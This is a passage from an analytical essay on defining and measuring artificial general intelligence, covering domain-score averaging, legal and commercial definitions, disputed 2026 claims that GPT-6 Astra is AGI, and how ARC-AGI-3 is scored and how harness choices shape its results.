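| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, planning, working out what others think | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information in mind | 2 | 4 |
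| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new facts, events and preferences | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling things fluently and without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, musical judgment | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, comparing and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

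These figures are out of date. The 57% score is for a model from August 2025, so it does not describe the state of AI at the end of 2026. Hendrycks and colleagues list no later model on the project's page, so GPT-6 Astra has no official AGI score.

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll domains are open to challenge because they describe how abilities cluster in people, and abilities may cluster differently in machines. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) observe in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that language models can beat the average person on IQ tests without having the wider abilities those tests are supposed to indicate. At best, the tests track those abilities only in humans. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid part of this problem by testing every domain directly, so they don't have to infer a model's memory from its mathematical ability. But they still use a handful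 of tasks to represent each ability, and tasks that represent it well in people may not do so in a machine.

GPT-5's zero for memory storage also depends on what one counts as part of the system. The domain includes remembering a user's preferences and applying them later without a reminder. An OpenClaw agent does something like this when its harness loads a file of notes from last month, although the model's weights have retained nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues want to test the underlying ability, since a model can pass many ordinary tests by a workaround. The workaround may be good enough for someone hiring an assistant, but it doesn't show that the model has the faculties of an educated adult, since a person who relied on notes to the same extent would be diagnosed with a memory impairment.

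### What an average assumes

Adding up ten scores amounts to taking their arithmetic mean, and the choice of mean can greatly affect the result. A system that scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in long-term memory has an arithmetic mean of 90%. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0% because one score is zero.

| Invented system | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
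|---|---|---|
| 100% in nine domains, 0% in memory storage | 90% | 0% |
| 100% in nine domains, 1% in memory storage | 90.1% | 63% |
| 100% in nine domains, 10% in memory storage | 91% | 79% |
| 50% in all ten domains | 50% | 50% |

Using the arithmetic mean assumes that strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another, an assumption Fourati calls compensability in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025). It ranks a system that is brilliant but has very poor memory far above one that is mediocre in every domain. The geometric mean reverses that order because it treats every domain as indispensable. Fourati thinks this describes minds more accurately, since reasoning draws on working memory and learning depends on storing what is learned.

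The case of Henry Molaison, an American patient, gives some support to both sides. After brain surgery in 1953, he could form almost no new lasting memories of events. He needed care for the rest of his life, which fits Fourati's view that one missing faculty can cripple the whole. But he held conversations and did well on intelligence tests, so a measure that put his general intelligence near zero would be a bad one.

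The geometric mean also requires more precise scores than the tests can provide. In the table, raising one domain from 0% to 1% adds 63 points to the overall score, and no test of memory is precise enough to justify that difference. Fourati avoids zeros by setting a floor of one millionth, and so obtains 16% for GPT-5 where the strict formula gives 0%. The 16% is an artefact of the floor, since a floor of 1% would give about 39% from the same domain scores. The measure Fourati recommends averages over a range of means, from the arithmetic to one that penalises low scores even more than the geometric, and gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%. This is a reasonable compromise, but the result depends on the range, and someone else could choose a different one.

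The overall score also depends on how the domains are weighted. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to 44%.

Google DeepMind's newer framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), divides general intelligence into its own set of ten faculties. It proposes testing systems on tasks withheld from their developers, which yields a profile of strengths and weaknesses instead of an average score. According to Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, a system would count as AGI under this standard only if, in all ten faculties, it at least matched the median of a representative sample of adults with a secondary education.

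Reaching the adult median on all ten faculties is a strict test of "human-level" intelligence. Half of the adults in the sample fall below the median on any one faculty, and if the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would reach the median on all of them. They are related, so the real share is higher, but many ordinary adults would still fail. The test may be the right standard for a machine meant to stand in for anybody, but it is a poor account of what makes a particular person's intelligence general.

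### Criteria with legal or commercial force

Regulators and companies have needed definitions that lawyers can apply, and they have given up a good deal of psychology to get them.

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a model is "general-purpose" if it displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. That wording doesn't specify exactly which models qualify, so the European Commission offered a rule of thumb in guidelines of July 2025. A model probably qualifies if its developer used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train it and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The rule has exceptions. For example, the Commission says a model that can only transcribe speech would fall outside the definition even if its training had used ten times that much computation, because its range of tasks is narrow. Providers of general-purpose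 models have had to document them and respect copyright rules since August 2025, and the Act's timetable gave the Commission power to enforce those duties from August 2026.

Computation serves as a stand-in for breadth because it is easy to measure and hard to dispute. It also tends to go with breadth, since developers rarely use that much computation on a single-purpose model. The threshold is very low compared with anything researchers mean by AGI, so many models that nobody would call human-level count as general-purpose under EU law.

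OpenAI's 2018 charter measures breadth by paid work, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The term also set a limit in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in 2019 and became OpenAI's preferred commercial partner for every model short of AGI. Kahn recounts a report by The Information that the two companies' 2023 agreement defined AGI as technology capable of generating at least $100 billion in profits. In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration that OpenAI had achieved AGI.

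A profit threshold hardly measures generality. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, largely by selling advertisements, and a system as versatile as any graduate could lose money if rivals sold the same thing for less. The threshold made sense as a way to divide revenue between two companies.

The clause no longer seems to be in force. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, compared two announcements. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been reached were unchanged. In April, OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* set out new terms, under which OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models through 2032. Willison takes the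 quoted phrase to mean that reaching AGI no longer changes anything. He is inferring this from a summary of the contract, but the phrase has no other obvious purpose. If he is right, OpenAI could announce AGI five months later without affecting what it owed Microsoft.

### The claim that AGI has arrived

*OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 3 September that Brockman, OpenAI's president, presented the claim as a personal judgment: "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days later, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026), a review by a researchers' association, notes that neither man offered a definition, test or threshold.

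Huang had made the same claim in March on Lex Fridman's podcast, where Fridman's criterion was an AI that could start a technology company and build it to a value of $1 billion. Huang said that this was already possible, but pointed out that Fridman hadn't required the company to last. He put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked in September whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang plainly does, since OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. That is a reason to ask for his evidence, but it doesn't affect what Astra can do.

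Chen and colleagues made a better argument than Huang's in the *Nature* commentary mentioned earlier. Months before Astra came out, they based their case on conversation and expert-level problem solving. They did not require revolutionary discoveries, since most people never make one, but by September there was evidence of such a discovery too. OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, and reported that one of its models had found the proof and that Astra had then formalised and verified it. However, AGI Society notes that a more capable internal model, not Astra, found the solution. If a company built ten models that each mastered one field, it would have ten narrow systems, so a claim about the breadth of one system can't rely on another's results.

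Blaise Agüera y Arcas has argued since 2023 that language was the decisive step toward general AI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, he and Peter Norvig contrasted older systems, whose designers fixed the task in advance, with language models, which will attempt any task a user can put into words. On this view, the early language models were general but often performed badly, much as the first general-purpose computers were general but slow.

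Goldfeder and colleagues reply that language isn't enough, and cite a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. The test requires a robot body as well as a mind, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills for that reason. A paralysed person who could tell a helper where to look for the filters would have shown the intelligence involved. The more serious difficulty with Agüera y Arcas's argument is that a model that will attempt any task has a general interface, but whether it has general competence depends on how often it succeeds.

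On that question, AGI Society assembled what it could find. It reviewed tests going back to Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine has to pass for a person in written conversation, and set Astra's published results beside them. For several of the classic tests, the only evidence came from earlier GPT models, and nobody had evaluated Astra at all on some of the other abilities that researchers have proposed. Where OpenAI had reported results, they varied widely:

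- 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems
- 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the operation of a computer desktop
- 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a command line
- 41.4% on AutomationBench

It also did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The benchmark's makers warn that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

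Each benchmark's designers decided how hard to make it, so the percentages in the list don't establish that Astra is brilliant at mathematics and middling at office work. A score of 41% on tasks that most professionals fail would be more impressive than 90% on tasks that any clerk could do. The scores show that Astra works across a wide range of tasks, but without human results on the same tasks, they don't show how it compares with an educated adult in each area. AGI Society's conclusion that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI" seems right.

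Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, listed ten very different tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks include following a film well enough to laugh at the right moments, mastering a new video game within hours and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Roytburg presents the list as a way of making "a well-educated adult" concrete, but hardly any well-educated adults could write such a screenplay. The consultancy Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* makes the same objection, which has some force because Marcus also co-authored Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which has no such requirement. The objection applies only to tasks that exceed ordinary ability, and a system that couldn't learn a new game in an afternoon would still lack something that most adults have.

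Some of the evidence against the claim does not test it directly. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that AGI had "absolutely" not arrived and described asking a model to move his playlists from one music service to another. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. However, the model was GPT-5.6, and the dispute was about Astra. Halperin also argued that if investors expected AI to bring very fast growth, interest rates after inflation would rise by roughly one percentage point for every extra point of growth, and nothing like that had happened. Interest rates are a useful measure of what investors expect of the economy, but they measure breadth only indirectly, because a general system could be expensive or firms could be slow to adopt it.

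Aguilera Briones examined how much the verdict on whether a system is AGI depends on the definition. He took a strong claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and judged it against several families of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only the family based on task performance supported it, which was partly to be expected because the claim was itself about task performance. Definitions based on DeepMind's levels, psychological domains and learning efficiency did not support it, and the economic definition could not be decided without data on whether AI was replacing workers. He did all the scoring himself, and the evidence is now old, so the particular verdicts may have changed. But the people who disagreed about Astra in September mostly accepted the same test results, as one would expect if the verdict depends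 largely on the definition.

### Whether there is a line to cross

A more radical response is that the dispute has no answer because "general" has no definite meaning. Milton Mueller considers the whole idea of AGI incoherent, and the variety of definitions gives his view some support, since the standard may be a median adult, an expert, a profitable product or a mind that surpasses everyone's. But disagreement over a word does not make every use of it incoherent. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition is clear enough to produce a number, and one can reject their choice of domains while understanding what they measured. Mueller's objection does rule out switching definitions mid-argument, for instance by using a conversation test to show that a system is AGI and then inferring that it can run a laboratory.

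Goldfeder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, argue that human intelligence, the supposed model of generality, is not general. Evolution made people good at what kept their ancestors alive, such as walking, seeing and getting on with one another, and people can't perceive their blind spots outside those abilities. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the best chess player in history, yet ordinary software beats him easily. They conclude that he is good at chess only by the standards of a species that is bad at it. A definition of general intelligence that takes humans as its standard therefore contradicts itself.

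Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general in the way a computer is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Their argument is stronger on this point, because an ability that would take longer than a lifetime to use matters little in practice.

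A simpler reply is that "general" does not mean "unlimited". A doctor can be a general practitioner without performing heart surgery. Carlsen loses to the software at chess, but he can drive, cook and give interviews, which the software cannot. Goldfeder and colleagues grant that people can do, or quickly learn, a wide range of things, and the ordinary contrast with narrow systems requires only that.

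They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, a result in learning theory that no learning method does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. For each possible world in which a pattern continues, there is another in which it breaks off, and a method that does well in the first does badly in the second. So nothing can be general in the sense of doing well at everything, but most of those possible problems are patternless noise that nobody will ever want to solve. The problems people face share a great deal of structure, such as objects that persist, causes that precede effects and languages with grammar, and the theorem doesn't prevent one system from exploiting all of it.

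Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, puts a related objection in mathematical form. He defines a system's generality as its average performance over a set of tasks, weighted by how often each occurs:

G(A) = E[Π(τ, A; B)], with τ drawn from μ

Here A is the system, τ is a task, Π is the system's score on that task, B is its budget of time, memory and other resources, and μ is the task distribution, which gives each kind of task its weight. E is the average over tasks. The expression has no value without μ, so Majumdar considers the bare statement that a system "is AGI" undefined rather than true or false.

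Whether an agent passes a test of breadth can depend on the mix of tasks. Suppose a test covers programming and dealing with people, the pass mark is 0.6, and an agent scores 0.9 on the first and 0.3 on the second. The agent averages 0.78 and passes if programming makes up 80% of the tasks, but averages 0.42 and fails if it makes up 20%. A software company and a nursing home could therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about the same agent, because they need different mixes of tasks.

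Someone who defends the idea of generality can accept that it depends on a chosen distribution of tasks and give up very little. Whether a person is tall also depends on a comparison group, but once someone names the group, there are facts about who is tall. "Competent at most of the tasks that office workers do" specifies a distribution, at least roughly. Many disputes about generality would improve if people said which distribution they had in mind.

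Majumdar draws the stronger conclusion that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can destroy a system's generality. How worrying this is depends on what "small" means. If it means replacing a few tasks, only a system that had barely passed would fail, because with scores between 0 and 1, shifting 1% of the weight to other tasks can lower the average by at most 0.01. If it means altering every task slightly, for example by rewording each question, the average could collapse if the system is brittle enough, and mathematics alone can't show how brittle real systems are.

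He also argues that no procedure can certify AGI infallibly, even one that the system runs on itself. His argument applies a classic theorem that no program can correctly determine from other programs' code how all of them will behave. There can still be evidence that a system is AGI, and people already judge doctors and bridges without infallible procedures.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel understand general intelligence as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. This ability varies by degree along many dimensions, and any formula for combining them will be arbitrary, because an equally plausible formula would give a very different result. They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and worse than a child at others, with errors that few people would make. Neither a silly mistake nor a brilliant result in one field therefore shows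 whether a system has general intelligence. They also note that claims about intelligence growing exponentially assume it can be measured as a single quantity.

Despite this, the distinction between narrow and general remains. A vague boundary can still have clear cases on either side. Nobody can say how many hairs separate a bald man from a hairy one, yet most men are plainly one or the other. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess machines and driverless cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". Chess machines are also narrower than GPT-6 Astra, and would come out broader only if nearly the whole list were chess problems.

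Astra and a well-educated adult are harder to rank. Astra knows far more mathematics than almost anyone alive, but the adult remembers last year and can learn a new job without a file of notes. Neither is better at everything, so the ranking depends on how much weight each ability gets, and reasonable people weight them differently. Brockman and Marcus are disagreeing about a comparison of this kind when Brockman says that AGI has arrived and Marcus says that it hasn't.

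## Criteria based on how efficiently a system learns

Some researchers judge generality by how well a system learns something new rather than by what it already knows, which avoids having to weight one ability against another. A chess engine plays better than any grandmaster, but only the grandmaster could learn bridge, and on this view "general" refers to that ability to learn.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

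Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter gave this idea a mathematical form in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They understood intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote an agent's intelligence as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π)

- π is the agent, described by a rule that determines its next action from everything it has observed so far.
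- μ is an environment, a program that answers each action with an observation and a reward. (In Majumdar's formula, μ stood for the mix of tasks.) The sum covers every environment a computer could run in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(μ,π) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
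- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts for 1/1,024 as much as one that takes 10.

The agent starts without knowing which environment it is in and has to work that out from what happens. Any reward it misses in the meantime lowers V, so an agent can do well across so many environments only by learning quickly.

Nobody can calculate Υ for a real system, because the sum has infinitely many terms and, more fundamentally, because no program can compute K for every environment. If a program a few thousand bits long could do so, a small addition would let it search for the first environment whose K exceeds a million and print it. The extended program would then be a description of that environment only a few thousand bits long. This is a contradiction, because a K above a million means that the shortest description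 is more than a million bits long.

Researchers can approximate Υ by testing an agent on a random sample of short programs, but the result depends on the programming language they use to measure program length. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a strange enough choice of language can give almost any agent a very high or very low score. Υ also ignores prior knowledge and computing time, so an agent could start with enormous knowledge, or compute for a billion years between moves, without lowering its score.

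### Chollet's definition

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, built some of those costs into his definition. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. It depends on how much skill a system gains over a range of tasks, given the relevant knowledge it started with (its priors), the practice it had (its experience) and how far the test differed from the practice (the generalisation difficulty). Leaving out the averaging and weighting, each task contributes roughly

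skill × difficulty / (priors + experience)

Suppose two programs each win 80% of their games at a new card game. One program's designers wrote most of the strategy into it and then had it practise until it had met nearly every situation that could arise. The other began with a general grasp of cards and turn-taking and played a few dozen games. With invented numbers for the amounts of information involved, they compare as follows:

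| | Skill | Difficulty | Priors | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily prepared program | 0.8 | 0.1 | 900 | 100 | 0.00008 |
| Newcomer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 0.004 |

By this measure, the newcomer is fifty times as intelligent, although an observer who saw only the scores could not tell the two apart. Chollet argued that developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a fixed task with enough built-in knowledge or enough practice, so one can learn little about a system from its skill alone.

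His full formula measures priors, experience and difficulty using Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can compute it either. As a practical substitute, he devised a set of puzzles called ARC, now ARC-AGI-1. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025.

### Games without instructions

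The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes its design. The foundation, usually called ARC Prize, is a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing explains what the keys do or how to win. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and relied on knowledge that nearly everyone has: objects persist and collide, shapes can be symmetrical, things fall, and some things pursue goals. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers considered two games too similar if they found a single program that could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

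There are 135 games. ARC Prize published 25 of them, uses 55 to test commercial models, and reserves the other 55 for a competition.

ARC Prize lists goal-setting among the abilities the games test and calls it a cornerstone of autonomy. But the model's instructions include "Your goal is to win", and the model only has to discover what the designers decided counts as winning. A high score is therefore evidence of learning and operational independence, but it has no bearing on whether a system could choose its own goals.

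To establish a human standard, ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public at a test centre in San Francisco. Each person had no instructions and one attempt at each game they played, and earned a session fee plus $5 for each game they finished. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it completed every level.

The claim that humans can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games does not mean that a typical person solves them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people completed 145 of 342 attempts at the public games, or 42%. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried the hardest did.

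### How the scoring works

The score for a level compares the number of actions an agent took, a, with a human baseline, h:

S = (h/a)²

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus. The paper's text caps a level's score at 115%, but its equation applies the cap before squaring, which allows 132%. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more, and an agent can't use the bonus to make up for levels it never finished.

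Squaring heavily penalizes inefficiency. In a six-level game, an agent that clears the first three levels with the same number of actions as the human baseline and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or 29%. An agent that clears all six but takes twice the baseline number of actions scores 25%.

ARC Prize first set h at the second-best player's count for each level. It switched to the median player's count because one lucky run could set a standard that no amount of reasoning would reach. Only people who completed the level count toward the median, so the baseline represents a competent player rather than the average tester. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

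The benchmark counts only moves in the game as actions. It does not count thinking, however long it takes, or anything the model learned before the game began. This makes the benchmark narrower than Chollet's definition. It measures experience directly, but it controls for prior knowledge only by using games that are supposed to be new. If a company had trained its model on thousands of similar games, no one could tell from the score.

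### The early failures

At the launch in March, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of four leading models, at 0.5%. The next releases scored lower, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of the two models. AI tools compared the models' reasoning with a written strategy for each game, and a person checked the findings. The models often mistook a new game for a familiar one. GPT-5.5 took a game about key combinations for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a wall of bricks. In a game based on reflections, it correctly described the mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi instead of using what it had found.

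Opus 4.7 tended to commit too early to a theory of how a game worked. In one game, it wrongly believed that a click teleported its character, but the first level was forgiving enough that it still finished in 37 actions. The next level required the player to push shapes into matching places, and Opus 4.7 kept clicking on the targets to try to fill them.

All this looks like a failure to learn, which Chollet's account of intelligence would explain by saying that the models remembered many games but had little ability to form a theory of an unfamiliar one. In July, however, OpenAI found that part of the problem came from ARC Prize's harness, which discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the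 game afresh each time.

OpenAI changed both settings for GPT-5.6 Sol, keeping the model's reasoning after each action and replacing the cut-off with "compaction", which summarises a long history to make room. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated about a sixth as much text. OpenAI tested only its own model, so the experiment does not show what went wrong with Opus 4.7.

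The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 had just scored. These figures don't establish which model was better, because Sol's came from the public set of games and Opus 5's from the withheld set. Sol had scored only 7.8% on the withheld set with ARC Prize's harness.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The "standard" harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward the notes it chooses to write. The "provider adapter" also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores on the withheld games of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter.

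The adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000, because the model did not have to keep reconstructing its own reasoning. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points higher than Astra's score at maximum effort without the adapter.

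With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines even after machines could finish the games. But it found that once leading models understand a game's rules, they generally play about as efficiently as people or better.

Astra's notes suggest that it did this by inventing a shorthand for each game, which recorded the positions of objects, what each control did and the order of its planned moves. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step refers to a coloured mechanism. GPT-5.5 had named the right idea but then strayed from it, whereas Astra put the idea into a form it could calculate with.

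### Whether memory counts as help

ARC Prize originally refused, with good reason, to use any specialised harness for its official scores, because such results reflect the work of the people who wrote the software. A team at Duke University had built a harness after studying three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it. As an extreme demonstration, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

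Preserved reasoning is different, because it contains nothing about the games except what the model has worked out for itself. The Decoder reports that Chollet made this distinction in his reply to OpenAI. He ruled out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that every customer can use. OpenAI adds that it trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and that ChatGPT and Codex run them that way.

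ARC Prize defends the standard harness partly on grounds of fairness, because companies' memory systems differ. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions, deciding for itself what to write down. Both tests measure how much a model can learn, the standard test with the model's own visible notes as its only memory and the adapter test with the memory that its maker designed for it.

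The adapter allows a fairer comparison with people, since the human testers could also remember their reasoning between moves, but the score then measures the model and its memory software together. The standard harness is better for comparisons with earlier models. The Next Web criticises the many reports, including its own, that compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is still an eightfold rise in under two months.

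Other harnesses are harder to classify. Zeng, Wang and colleagues built one called Schema, which has a model write a game's rules as a program, check the program against everything the model has seen so far, and use the program to plan. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, they report scoring 99% on the public games with Claude models, without changing the models' weights. The figure is somewhat inflated because they reran any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model and kept the better result.

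An experiment in *Schema* (2026), a paper on the system, shows what the checking adds. Without it, an agent assumed that it could reuse the stations that supplied its energy. It carried on for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction, returned to a spent station and ran out of energy. The advice to test a theory against what happens would help with almost any unfamiliar system, so Schema does not simply give the agent answers to the benchmark. But people chose that advice with this benchmark in mind, so they deserve some of the credit for the score.

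### The leaderboard at the end of 2026

The scores below are for the withheld games. The "highest listed" figures for models released since September come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not label the harness. The later standard-harness figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Date | Standard harness | Highest listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | 0.5% |
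| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The benchmark is therefore saturated only for the strongest models, and only when they use their makers' memory features. Without those features, even the best model loses almost a fifth of the marks. Inkling 2 Small, a weaker model that Thinking Machines released in November, scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

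A weaker model can get much further if people build the right system around it. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to ARC Prize's competition that ran an open Chinese model on a single graphics card with no internet access. Its agents tried short bursts of moves and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. The entry scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, which Frieder attributes to many separate choices of design and training. The system was engineered for this contest, so its result is weaker evidence of the model's generality than Astra's is.

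### What a perfect score establishes

ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but says it is not claiming Astra is AGI. Some readers will suspect ARC Prize of changing its criteria for AGI after the fact. When it released its human data, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." If the gap between people and machines was proof that AGI had not arrived, closing that gap might seem to prove that AGI now has.

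Most adults can learn a simple game, so a system's failure to learn one was good evidence that it wasn't AGI, but success meets only one of many requirements. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its games have fixed rules and definite endings, and the median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. They don't test the kind of learning needed to manage a hospital ward, which takes years and involves conflicting goals and feedback that is slow and often misleading.

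Saturation does remove the argument, which sceptics relied on in the spring, that AI falls short of general intelligence because it cannot learn an unfamiliar task without instructions. They now need a different reason, or have to show that the games were more familiar than they seemed. ARC Prize suspects that leading models had trained on many similar puzzles before they took its earlier tests.

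The complaint about moving goalposts applies more strongly to the series as a whole. ARC Prize describes what it measures as the "residual gap" between AI and human-level AGI and replaces each test once machines pass it, so no single result could confirm that AGI exists. Chollet has suggested that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This criterion is usable, though it partly measures how inventive the task designers are.

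### Energy and data

People still learn the games far more cheaply. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, while Astra's adapter run cost about $340 per game. ARC Prize also estimates that a tester's brain used electricity worth 0.067 cents per game. Comparing that figure with Astra's cost is misleading, because the price of running Astra covers chips, buildings and profit as well as electricity.

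It would be odd to call a machine narrow if it could do everything a person can but used a thousand times the power. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a program with no neural network that solves 13% of ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles for $0.000035 each. It would be equally odd to call this program more general than Astra just because it is cheaper.

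Data is a better candidate. Joscha Bach's complaint that a truly intelligent system would not have to take in the whole internet is about priors in Chollet's sense. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, the independent researcher Mithil Vakde tests how far a network can get without them. He trains a small network from scratch on only about a thousand puzzles, using one graphics card for an hour and a half. It solves 44% of ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2, where the best language models now exceed 95%. So far, the systems trained on the most text are the best at learning new tasks.

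Defenders of language models often reply that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining for people. This is partly right, since babies are not blank slates, but the human genome would fit on a CD or two, so it can't hold nearly as much detail as a training set. People do seem to learn more from less data. Whether that makes them more general depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone choosing a system to learn an unfamiliar job will care how many examples of that job it needs, and on the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra needed less experience than people did. Pretraining data also counts if the question is whether the system learns as people do.

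Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, proposes a related line between narrow and general capability, based on how much human tuning a system needs. He grants that large models cover a very wide range of tasks, but he thinks they remain "broader narrow intelligence" because people still choose their settings and because they can't change their own structure. For example, he observes that a large language model doesn't become a decision tree when given a problem that suits one.

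It can write one, however. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, Astra wrote a separate set of tools for each game, including a maze solver to which it later added rules for combat and moving guards. If the programs a model writes count as part of the system, the system adapts its structure all the time. Kriuk also requires that people choose none of a system's settings, but this tests how engineers built the system more than what it can learn. A model that learned any job unaided would fail his test if its designers had chosen its settings beforehand.

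### Invention

ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will target an "invention gap" with tasks that can't be solved by applying known ideas.

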